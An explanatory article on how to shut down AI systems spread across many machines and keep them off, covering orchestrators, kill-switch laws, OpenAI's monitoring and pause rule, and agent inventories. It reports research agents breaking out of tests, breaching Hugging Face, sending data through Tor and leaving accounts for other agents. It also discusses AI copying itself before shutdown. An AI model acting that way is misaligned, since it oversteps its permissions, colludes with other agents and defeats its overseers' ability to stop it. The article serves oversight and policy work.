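# Shutting down AI systems that run on many machines, and keeping them off

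## The parts of a distributed AI system and what stopping it means

Shutting down an AI system means halting a trained model and the software that lets it act, and keeping both halted until someone with the authority to restart them decides to do so. This is easy on a single computer, where an operator can end the program or cut the power. A large model in commercial service runs as many copies on many machines, often in several data centres, managed by software that restarts whatever fails. Halting it requires a decision, a stop order (the instruction to halt, sent through any channel), a way to check the result and a barrier against restarts. The whole arrangement is known in public debate as a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses that term and "emergency shutdown system" interchangeably for anything that lets an organization quickly shut down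 the processes that seem to be feeding an ongoing harmful event.

### The route of one request

A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. Each running copy is called an instance. Large models do not fit on one chip. For example, 600 billion weights at one byte each take up 600 gigabytes. Engineers therefore split an instance across several chips, and often across several connected machines, called nodes.

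*RTP-LLM* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the software Alibaba uses to serve models to more than 100 million users. A load balancer sends each user's question to one of several identical front-end programs. The front end cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments the model processes, and forwards them to a scheduler called the Master, which tracks which machines are up and how busy each one is. In one of the two layouts the paper describes, the Master sends the request to a "prefill" node, which processes the whole question at once and caches its intermediate results. A "decode" node then produces the answer token by token. The cache spans the graphics processors' memory, the node's main memory, the main memory of other nodes and shared storage. *Cascade* (2026), a paper on scheduling such services, describes the same structure at data-centre scale, with one global scheduler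 above many instances and hardware in which a single rack links 18 nodes.

For a chatbot the route ends there. An agent is a model joined to software, called a harness, that gives it memory and tools and runs it in a loop so that it can take actions over many steps. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, divides an agent into a harness, a sandbox where the model can run code and edit files, and a session, which is a log of everything that has happened. Credentials (the passwords, tokens or keys that let a program use a service) stay in a vault outside the sandbox. Large installations usually add a job queue, where tasks wait until an instance is free.

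### Why reliability works against shutdown

Operators spread a service over many nodes for capacity, but more nodes mean more frequent failures. If a node fails once in three years on average, a service on 1,000 nodes loses nearly one a day. So engineers make every part replaceable. An orchestrator is software that starts, places and restarts programs across nodes. It compares the number of running instances with a declared target, such as forty, and starts new ones when there are too few. In Alibaba's system, each inference node has a companion service that restarts the inference program after a failure. Jobs also write checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights or of the running job, so that work can resume from them.

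Agent systems can also replace failed parts automatically. Anthropic's first design kept the harness, session log and sandbox in one container, an isolated environment for running software, so when the container failed, the session was lost. In the current design, the harness reports a failed container to the model as a failed tool call. If the model tries again, a new container starts from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the session log and continues from the last event.

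These mechanisms handle a deliberate kill the same way as a crash unless someone builds in a way to tell them apart. If an administrator ends a process on one node, the orchestrator treats this as an outage and repairs it. Faster loading makes the problem worse because a model can return sooner after it is stopped. Tan and colleagues report that their software loads models of more than 600 billion parameters in minutes, where they say existing systems need hours.

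Cutting a data centre's grid connection may not shut it down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. A kill switch on a factory floor halts one physical machine, but AI services are spread across data centres around the world, and no single switch turns them off (The Indian Express, 2026).

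### The emergency stop

Nineteenth-century factories worked out much of what a stop has to achieve. Old Schwamb Mill's *Call the Engineer* (2023) describes a push button in the mill's glue room with a code written on the wall beside it. Three bells meant "Emergency Stop at once", and the signal apparently went to an engineer in a cellar across the lane, so the speed of the stop depended on how fast he responded. *Improvement in electrical stop-motions for machinery* (Maertens, 1873) describes a stop that didn't need an engineer to respond. An electric circuit ran through the rooms of a mill and powered a magnet that held up a weight. Breaking the circuit at any point let the weight fall and close the engine's throttle, and nobody could restart the machinery until the circuit was whole. *Stopping apparatus for engines* (Nash, 1894) also put push buttons around a factory, but they closed a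 circuit that was normally open, so a severed wire would have disabled a button without stopping the engine. Designers of AI shutdowns also have to choose between a system that stops when a signal is lost and one that stops when a signal is sent. A lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless it is renewed, follows Maertens's design.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation now requires stop controls to take priority over start controls. Where machines work together, the emergency stop must also be able to halt related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. A machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) finds that emergency buttons, dead-man's controls and reactor shutdown rods all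 place the ability to halt a process in its surroundings rather than in the process itself.

### Four tests for "stopped"

For a distributed AI system, these demands come down to four tests. The system has stopped only if it passes all of them.

1. Nothing is executing: no instance produces output, and no harness, tool or script that belongs to the system runs on any node.
2. No earlier instruction is still taking effect. Payments, scheduled jobs and requests to other programs from before the halt have run their course, or someone has cancelled them.
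3. Nothing will restart by itself, whether through an orchestrator, a timer, a job queue or the return of power.
4. Nobody can restart it without authority.

Whether a system has stopped depends on which parts the question covers, as a hypothetical case shows. A wholesaler runs a purchasing agent as six instances on three nodes. At 13:50 the agent sends the bank an order for 80 supplier payments, due at 18:00. At 14:00 an administrator ends every process on the nodes and switches them off, and by 14:01 nothing is executing. The bank still makes the payments at 18:00. The orchestrator, which runs on a different machine, still has a target of six instances, so when the morning shift switches the nodes on at 06:00, six instances start and take up the 25 tasks left in the queue. Even if the administrator had set the target to zero and emptied the queue, the weights would still be in shared storage,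 where a contractor with an unrevoked credential could load them and start the agent again.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. They argue that switching off the source may prevent further damage but does not undo what people and other systems have already done with its output. The bank payments are one example, and no command to the agent's own machines can recall them.

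Resurrection is the unauthorized return of a stopped system, whether through automation, leftover copies or deliberate action. Engineers have partial remedies for resurrection and for nodes that fail to stop. Fencing makes the rest of the system refuse requests from a node that should have stopped, which limits what that node can do. A tombstone is a lasting record of a deletion that keeps an old copy from restoring what was deleted. A quorum is the number of authorized people or machines that must agree before an action takes effect. Requiring three people to approve a restart, for example, prevents someone from restarting the system with one stolen password.

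Halting a system can also cause damage, so the aim is to reach a safe state, in which the halted system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that an emergency stop be as fast as possible without adding risks, and that a machine not drop what it is holding when its power fails.

The tests need separate answers even in a purpose-built system such as Control Room, a service OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the software that runs the company's research models checks with Control Room before it fulfils a job's request for output, and refuses if someone has marked the job as stopped. The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds. This ends inference for the job, but the job still fails the first test because its own code keeps running, and that code may carry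 out steps the model chose a minute earlier.

### Degrees of stopping

Operators can stop a system to different degrees, and the degrees differ mainly in what survives.

| Degree | What the operator does | What remains | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limits requests, computing power or tools | Running instances with less reach | Lift the limit |
| Suspension | Freezes execution and saves its state | Checkpoints, weights, queued jobs | Resume where work broke off |
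| Termination | Ends the processes and discards their working memory | Weights in storage | Start new instances |
| Destruction of the weights | Erases every copy, backups included | Code, logs, effects already in the world | Train the model again |

Lawmakers also use some of these terms. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in late July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

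Throttling passes none of the four tests. It suits cases where the operator has doubts about a system that people depend on. Suspension passes the first test while the freeze lasts. The Machinery Regulation has a counterpart, the "operational stop", which leaves the energy supply to the moving parts connected. The regulation requires that the stopped condition be monitored and maintained. A suspended model needs the same monitoring because a single command may be enough to resume it.

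Destroying the weights may stop nothing on its own, because an instance that has already loaded them into memory can keep running after someone deletes the file. The operator therefore has to terminate running instances first. Destroying the weights also leaves earlier instructions in force and removes evidence that investigators may want. It prevents restarts only if the operator knows where every copy is.

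### Three settings

Which of these measures an operator can take depends on which parts of the system it runs. A talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) describes how the parts are divided for Anthropic's products. Customers who buy plain access to the model get its output and build the agent loop and infrastructure themselves. Those who use the company's software kit also get a harness, but host it themselves. Under the managed service, Anthropic handles the harness, sandbox, credentials and hosting.

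When an operator hosts a service itself, every part is on machines that the operator owns or rents and can in principle reach. The research agents that OpenAI shut down in July 2026 were hosted this way. The hard part is finding every instance, queue and scheduled job, and dealing with effects that have already spread beyond those machines.

When an agent runs on a customer's machine, the operator and the customer each control part of the system. The operator can refuse inference, which leaves the agent without a model to choose its next step. But scripts the agent has already started, and the credentials it was using, stay on hardware that only the customer can reach. If the customer also holds the weights, as with models that anyone may download, the operator cannot refuse inference and can only ask the customer to stop the agent.

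There are also copies that nobody takes responsibility for, such as stolen weights, a forgotten deployment, or a copy that an agent made on a machine it should not have used. Someone has to find these copies before anyone can stop them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that all of it would have to be found first. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an agent as one of five reasons an order to cut its power could fail. They think a power cut would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and many unclaimed copies would not fit that description.

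### When the code has already moved

A 2020 research agenda on AI and human survival leaves open the problem of what exactly shutdown means for a system that can send a copy of its source code to another AI system before anyone turns it off. According to the agenda, a plain power-down routine could work on many simple systems but fail on a powerful one that builds and runs copies of itself beforehand. A shutdown that leaves a few agents active is also dangerous, according to the agenda, because those agents act without the system that made their actions safe, like a pilot who takes off while the air traffic controllers are on strike.

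*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which would remove the usual reason to resist. It notes that even such a system might first release other powerful AI systems into the world to make sure that its own shutdown succeeds.

Source code is a small part of a present-day model, and hundreds of gigabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed than code. But a task can continue after its agent is stopped, even if no weights have moved, if another system has already taken over the instructions. The original machines would then pass all four tests while the work went on elsewhere.

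The tests therefore have to cover a system's descendants, but there is no settled definition of a descendant. The 2020 agenda calls for a broad definition that includes systems an AI creates intentionally, on someone's orders or by accident. It acknowledges that some definitions are too strict to apply in practice and others are too loose to guarantee safety even in theory. During an incident, an operator can use a cruder definition that counts everything the system started, copied or instructed before the halt as part of the system. This requires logs from before the halt, stored where the system could not alter them.

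## Deciding when to stop and who may order it

Someone with the authority to act has to judge whether an alarm justifies a stop order. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to port sweeps (searches across many machines for open network connections) inside its research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on that summer's events, responders traced the sweeps to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were using a server for software packages as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the company's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The alarm had worked, and the responders had understood much of what they saw. OpenAI has since begun to write down which findings call for a stop and who decides.

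### Responses short of a shutdown

A full stop is usually the most disruptive response to an alarm, so operators also need milder ones. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five classes. The paper predates the agent incidents of 2026, but its vocabulary is still in use, including in the main US bill on AI shutdown, which uses the phrase "deployment-corrections framework".

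| Response | Examples | A situation that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain customers, or serve only an approved list | A few customers misuse the model |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts, outputs or the number of applications | The harm grows with volume, as with misinformation |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, limit autonomy, shorten the text the model can take in | The model can produce designs for biological or chemical weapons |
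| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | The model proves unreliable in critical infrastructure |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Attackers defeat the safeguards faster than the developer can repair them |

Everything above the last row counts as throttling, and developers can combine the measures. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that they can now run agents for long stretches. Journalists then find that such agents are destabilizing a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and raises it again after several months. In another case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters,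 and the second company's model starts giving out a method for making airborne rabies. That company also considers keeping access open for approved customers, but decides that the attackers could hijack their accounts, and withdraws the model completely. The two cases differ in whether the company can still identify customers it can safely serve.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write down the triggers in advance. In their example, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It then calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older model. They favour automatic responses where a person would act too late. A filter has to block instructions for a pathogen before the user reads them, and stolen weights cannot be recovered. People can still act when no written threshold has been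 met, because nobody can list every failure in advance.

The authority to stop can also be shared. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to pause it. They also describe the Covid-19 vaccine trials, where either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill. Restarting took longer because the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. Letting one party stop the work but requiring several to be satisfied before it restarts is sensible when a pause does little harm and a mistake may be permanent.

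The framework works only while the developer controls access to the model, and the paper acknowledges that most of its restrictions are unenforceable once anyone can download the weights. The framework was also designed for models already serving customers. If the dangerous system is a research agent inside the company, there is no customer to block, so the company can only cut off the agent's tools and network access or stop the job.

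### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its default for research agents after the July incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI blog post, 18 August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

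Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, whereas in June the run continued. If port sweeps counted as violating a critical boundary, the same responders would now have to pause the run, because their investigation confirmed that the activity was real.

A pause can still come late, because an agent may keep working for an hour after first detection even if everyone meets OpenAI's targets. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag the activity, and the responders then have another 30 minutes. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. The company claims in its technical report that this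 system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim rests on OpenAI's own reconstruction and doesn't establish whether the people on call would have stopped the run.

The rule relies on people to act, so it does not work if they fail to answer a page. OpenAI said in the technical report that it was building infrastructure to terminate evaluations when paged staff do not respond within a short period. The stop service that OpenAI's *Control Room* presents now provides part of what this needs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a monitoring system can itself decide to end a job and send the termination request. Press accounts of *Control Room* do not mention a separate countdown that ends a job when nobody answers the page.

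There is some evidence that the monitors detect real problems. OpenAI says a monitor caught an incident in September in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October. But the company has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many false alerts have led to interventions, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitors stop too much or too little.

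For long sessions with a single user, OpenAI chose to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes lessons from the internal use of a model built for long tasks. These lessons led to a monitor that follows the whole session, pauses it when it detects the model bypassing a limit, and alerts the user, who can resume after a false alarm. A needless pause may delay one person by a few minutes. Pausing a large training run is far more expensive, which is a reason to let responders investigate first.

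### What an hour of delay costs

The choice between stopping at once and investigating first can be put as a calculation. Suppose the wholesaler in the earlier example sees its purchasing agent place several strange orders. Let p be the probability that the agent is really malfunctioning and F the cost of a false stop. Let D be the damage that a malfunctioning agent does in an hour, and t the number of hours staff need to find out. If the agent is sound, stopping it now wastes F. If it is faulty, waiting costs D × t. The cost of the stop itself drops out of the faulty case, because a faulty agent has to stop sooner or later anyway. Stopping at once is cheaper when

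(1 − p) × F < p × D × t

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + D × t)

Say a false stop costs $20,000, because staff must place a day's orders by hand, and a faulty agent wastes $50,000 an hour.

| Time needed to find out | Loss if the fault is real | Stop at once if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $25,000 | 44% |
| 1 hour | $50,000 | 29% |
| 4 hours | $200,000 | 9% |
| 24 hours | $1,200,000 | 1.6% |

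At a probability of 10%, stopping immediately has an expected cost of $18,000 (0.9 × $20,000). Waiting an hour costs $5,000 on average, and waiting four hours costs $20,000. So the wholesaler should investigate if it can get an answer within the hour, and stop the agent if the only person who understands it is on a four-hour flight. A slow investigation is a reason to stop early, but in practice people often wait when the alarm is unclear and the expert is absent.

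A partial measure can be better than either a full stop or doing nothing, but it loses much of its value if the system can work around it. Suppose the wholesaler can cap the agent's spending, which costs $2,000 if the alarm is false and prevents 80% of the damage if it is real. With an hour's investigation ahead, the cap is the cheapest choice when the probability that the alarm is real is between 4.8% and 64%. Above 64%, a full stop is cheaper. If the agent gets around the cap, so that the cap prevents only 20% of the damage, the cap is the cheapest choice only between 17% and 31%.

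The same formula gives a rough estimate of the harm that OpenAI's rule assumes. If "conclusively" means that responders must get the probability of danger below 1%, the company is acting as though the harm from running on would be 99 times the cost of a false stop. For the wholesaler, that would mean about $2 million of damage in an hour. A ratio that high is absurd for a few odd orders but plausible for agents that may be breaking into other companies.

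The harm from waiting and the harm from a false stop are both harder to estimate in practice. When an agent steals credentials or weights, most of the loss may occur in a single minute, so the expected loss over the whole wait should replace D × t. A false stop harms people who depend on the service. It also affects staff, since O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue" when a monitor raises too many alarms.

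### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for itself and can change it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill from U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make the ability to stop AI systems a legal duty and let the federal government order its use. The bill was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

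To be covered, an AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

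The secretary would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain four capabilities:

- stopping inference;
- ending users' access to the system;
- suspending an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk;
- shutting the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down", so unless the rules or the order set a stricter test, a company could claim to have complied once its model stops answering, even if scheduled jobs and scripts keep running. The department's voluntary standards for shutting systems down would be due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules.

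The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the secretary only to consider mandating a graduated response framework, although the sponsors' summary says the bill would "establish a graduated response framework". The steps would range from throttling to disabling a capability to shutdown, and would include moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

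An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which must occur outside structured testing. Any of these would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

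The last item is much broader than the others. It includes a system that subverts monitoring or gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but, read literally, it also covers an office agent that deletes some files to finish a task faster. The main check is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The incident must also have already occurred, so the secretary could not order a stop based only on a forecast.

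The secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the company to act. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restore the service if the order was a mistake, but it also leaves a complete copy that someone could restart. The secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress.

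A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Penalties are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so each day of disobeying the order could cost it more than 14 days' revenue. For a company earning $7.3 billion a year, $20 million is one day's revenue. The Attorney General could also sue, which may matter more to the largest companies.

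According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

The same article questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one that prompted it. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office blames GPT-5.6 Sol for the breach, but OpenAI found that an internal research model accounted for most of the activity. The government could argue that the incident stopped being a structured test when the agents left their test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.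 The unreleased model would still be a problem, because the bill defines a covered company by the technology it offers to outsiders.

### Who decides under other laws

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to shut down a model with its developer. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and make the developer responsible for using it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request by objecting. The bill can still advance through the Senate's slower, ordinary procedure.

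Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the power to stop a high-risk system to the people who use it. Providers of these systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must design them so that a human overseer can intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt them in a safe state. The duty depends on what the system is for, so it can apply to an inexpensive model and may not apply to a very large one used for other purposes. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

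California nearly enacted a shutdown duty in 2024. Under Senate Bill 1047, developers of the most expensive models could not have begun training until they were able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model, and every derivative that the developer controlled. Unlike H.R. 9917, the bill would have applied to models that the developer had not yet released. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

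| Measure | Who must be able to stop the system | Who decides to stop it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with large commercial models | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | In House committee at the latest report |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | The company | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate |
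| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseers of high-risk systems | The overseer | Law; applies from December 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the costliest models | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

A company that withdraws its model loses revenue immediately and may lose customers permanently. O'Brien and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from stopping, especially if less careful competitors kept selling, and suggested regulation or financial incentives to offset this. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) collects statements from supporters who want the law to do so. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down, and that Congress should settle the question before a crisis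 does. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute believes national security requires both the technical means and the legal authority to shut systems down.

Lieu's office also gives an example that suggests the government may shut down AI systems even without a law written for that purpose. It says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If officials will improvise such a power when they are worried enough, a statute with a defined trigger and access to a court could limit their power as well as grant it, which is a better argument for the bill than speed.

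The critics are right about speed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The Hugging Face compromise lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, too late for any official to order a stop. The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An order could still matter if an incident continues for weeks, or if a company knows about the danger and refuses to act.

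Thierer also thinks that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". The bill's safeguards include a proportionality requirement, consultation with two other senior officials, a report to Congress and the right to go to court. But the two officials can't veto an order, and the secretary who issued it also decides whether to reconsider it. The company must also be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or merely the terms of service. After a real incident, a secretary could try to use this requirement against particular users, and the bill gives them no appeal of their own.

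An honest mistake could be costly too. If a wrongful order cost a model's customers $10 million a day, and the company took its full 48 hours to petition and the secretary took the full five days to answer, the loss would reach $70 million before the first review ended. Paul raised a related worry about Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and computing thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt most such software from that duty, but a clinic whose software runs on a covered model would still be affected if an order stopped that model. Whether the clinic had a backup would depend on rules that the secretary must consider but need not adopt.

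Technical feasibility also limits the power. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill gives the department no access to developers' servers and no switch of its own, so the company carries out every order. Officials therefore cannot turn a model off by accident, and the government does not have to guard a switch that attackers would want to capture. But an order can achieve only what the company's controls can, and it does nothing about copies of the weights on other people's machines. The company would still need a way to check that an order is genuine, which the bill does not address.

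Thierer also objects that companies will do only what the law requires, which would leave "a sort of false baseline of safety". Reason compares the bill to the regulation of commercial drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for the weakness of the American drone industry. The comparison fits poorly, because H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company releases a model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network instead predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers whom their competitors cannot. Neither Thierer nor Beall offers evidence from AI companies, and the outcome probably depends on how demanding the department's rules are.

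The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, no test that a repaired model must pass and no named person to approve the restart. In the vaccine trials, a safety board had to investigate and regulators had to review its advice before the injections resumed. A company under a government stop order would have to ask the secretary to lift it or wait for a court to do so.

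## Listing what is running and choosing where to cut it off

Whoever carries out a stop order needs a list of everything the order covers. They also have to choose where to cut the system off, because ending an agent's process, revoking its passwords and switching off its machine each leave different things running.

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a shutdown in July 2026 that cut agents off at several points but did not remove everything they had left behind. AISI was running the agents through a hacking exercise with open internet access. On the morning of 28 July, a security alert flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had terminated every run and isolated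 the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. The agents' accounts and files remained on GitHub, and AISI had to work with GitHub to clear them up.

### What the inventory has to contain

An inventory for shutdown needs seven kinds of entry.

| Entry | What to record | What survives if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Every running copy of the model and the node it runs on | A copy that keeps answering requests |
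| Agents and their identities | Each harness, its account, its owner and any agents it started | A helper agent that outlasts the agent it was helping |
| Credentials | Every key, token and open login, and the services that accept it | Access for any program that holds the key |
| Copies of the weights | Shared storage, backups and copies on individual nodes | The means to start a new instance |
| Derived models | Versions trained further, and smaller models trained on the output | The same fault under another name |
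| Scheduled jobs | Timers, queues, pending orders and automatic triggers | Work that starts on its due date |
| Outside hosts | Customers' machines, rented servers and accounts at other companies | Code and accounts beyond the operator's reach |

A copy of an AI system can survive a shutdown without hiding or resisting. Suppose a developer at the wholesaler trains a copy of the purchasing model further on one branch's records and saves the result as "stock-helper". When the purchasing agent goes wrong, staff search for instances of the purchasing model and stop all six. Stock-helper has the same fault, but the search misses it because nobody recorded which model it came from, so it keeps placing orders.

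In the AISI case, the GitHub accounts belonged under "outside hosts" but were missing from the list. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left. Later agents found and used them. If staff had noticed only that agent and ended its process, the next one could still have used its accounts.

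The inventory also has to record how the entries connect: which agent holds which credential, where it runs and which model it calls. Otherwise staff cannot work out who else a cut will affect. Credentials need particular care because one agent may hold several kinds. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists four that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants operators to count:

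- API keys, which are passwords for programs;
- OAuth grants, which let one service act for a user in another;
- SSH keys, which open a command line on a remote machine;
- authenticated sessions, which are logins already in progress.

Changing a password may leave the other kinds working, and some tokens remain valid for a while after someone revokes them.

### Finding what the list has missed

A list that people fill in by hand goes out of date quickly, especially if agents can start other agents. It is safer to require agents to be registered before they can run. The service that issues credentials then gives them only to agents already listed with a named owner and an expiry date. An unregistered agent has no credential to work with unless it uses another agent's.

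Staff can also compare the register with a record that someone else keeps, such as the model provider's log of callers. Say the register holds 180 agents and a week's log shows 150, with 135 on both, making 195 different agents in total. The register includes 135 of the 150 agents in the log, or 90%. If it also includes 90% of all agents, the true total is 180 / 0.9 = 200, so five agents are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that agents missing from one list are no more likely than the rest to be missing from the second. That is optimistic, because an agent that someone set up on a private account will probably be missing from both, so the real number of unknown agents is likely to be higher than five.

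Outsiders sometimes notice a stray agent before its operator does. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC therefore encourages operators to make agent traffic easy to trace. An operator can use internet addresses that anyone can look up, or add identifying information to what its agents send, so that a company receiving strange requests can contact the operator.

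### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC published its interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. It plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. According to Turner, the agency wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. It warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough and that operators may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the model.

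Much of the remaining advice is about containing agents, but it also affects what operators can cut off in an emergency. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. It suggests using proxies, programs that sit between the agent and a service and add the credential to each request. The agent never holds the credential, so staff can cut its access at the proxy without having to find every copy of a key. The NCSC also advises separating the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible, which lets operators stop one without taking down the others.

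The NCSC also sets out four levels of network restriction (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet. Level 2 limits it to an approved list of destinations, and level 3 to the model's own service. At level 4 it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The effect of a network cut depends on the level. At level 3, blocking one connection cuts the agent off from both its model and the outside network. A level 4 agent, the most tightly contained, has no outside connection to block and can keep running on its local model, so stopping it in an emergency requires ending the process or taking away the machine. A similar scale for computing runs from agents that share machines with other work to agents on dedicated hardware, which can be switched off without harming unrelated programs.

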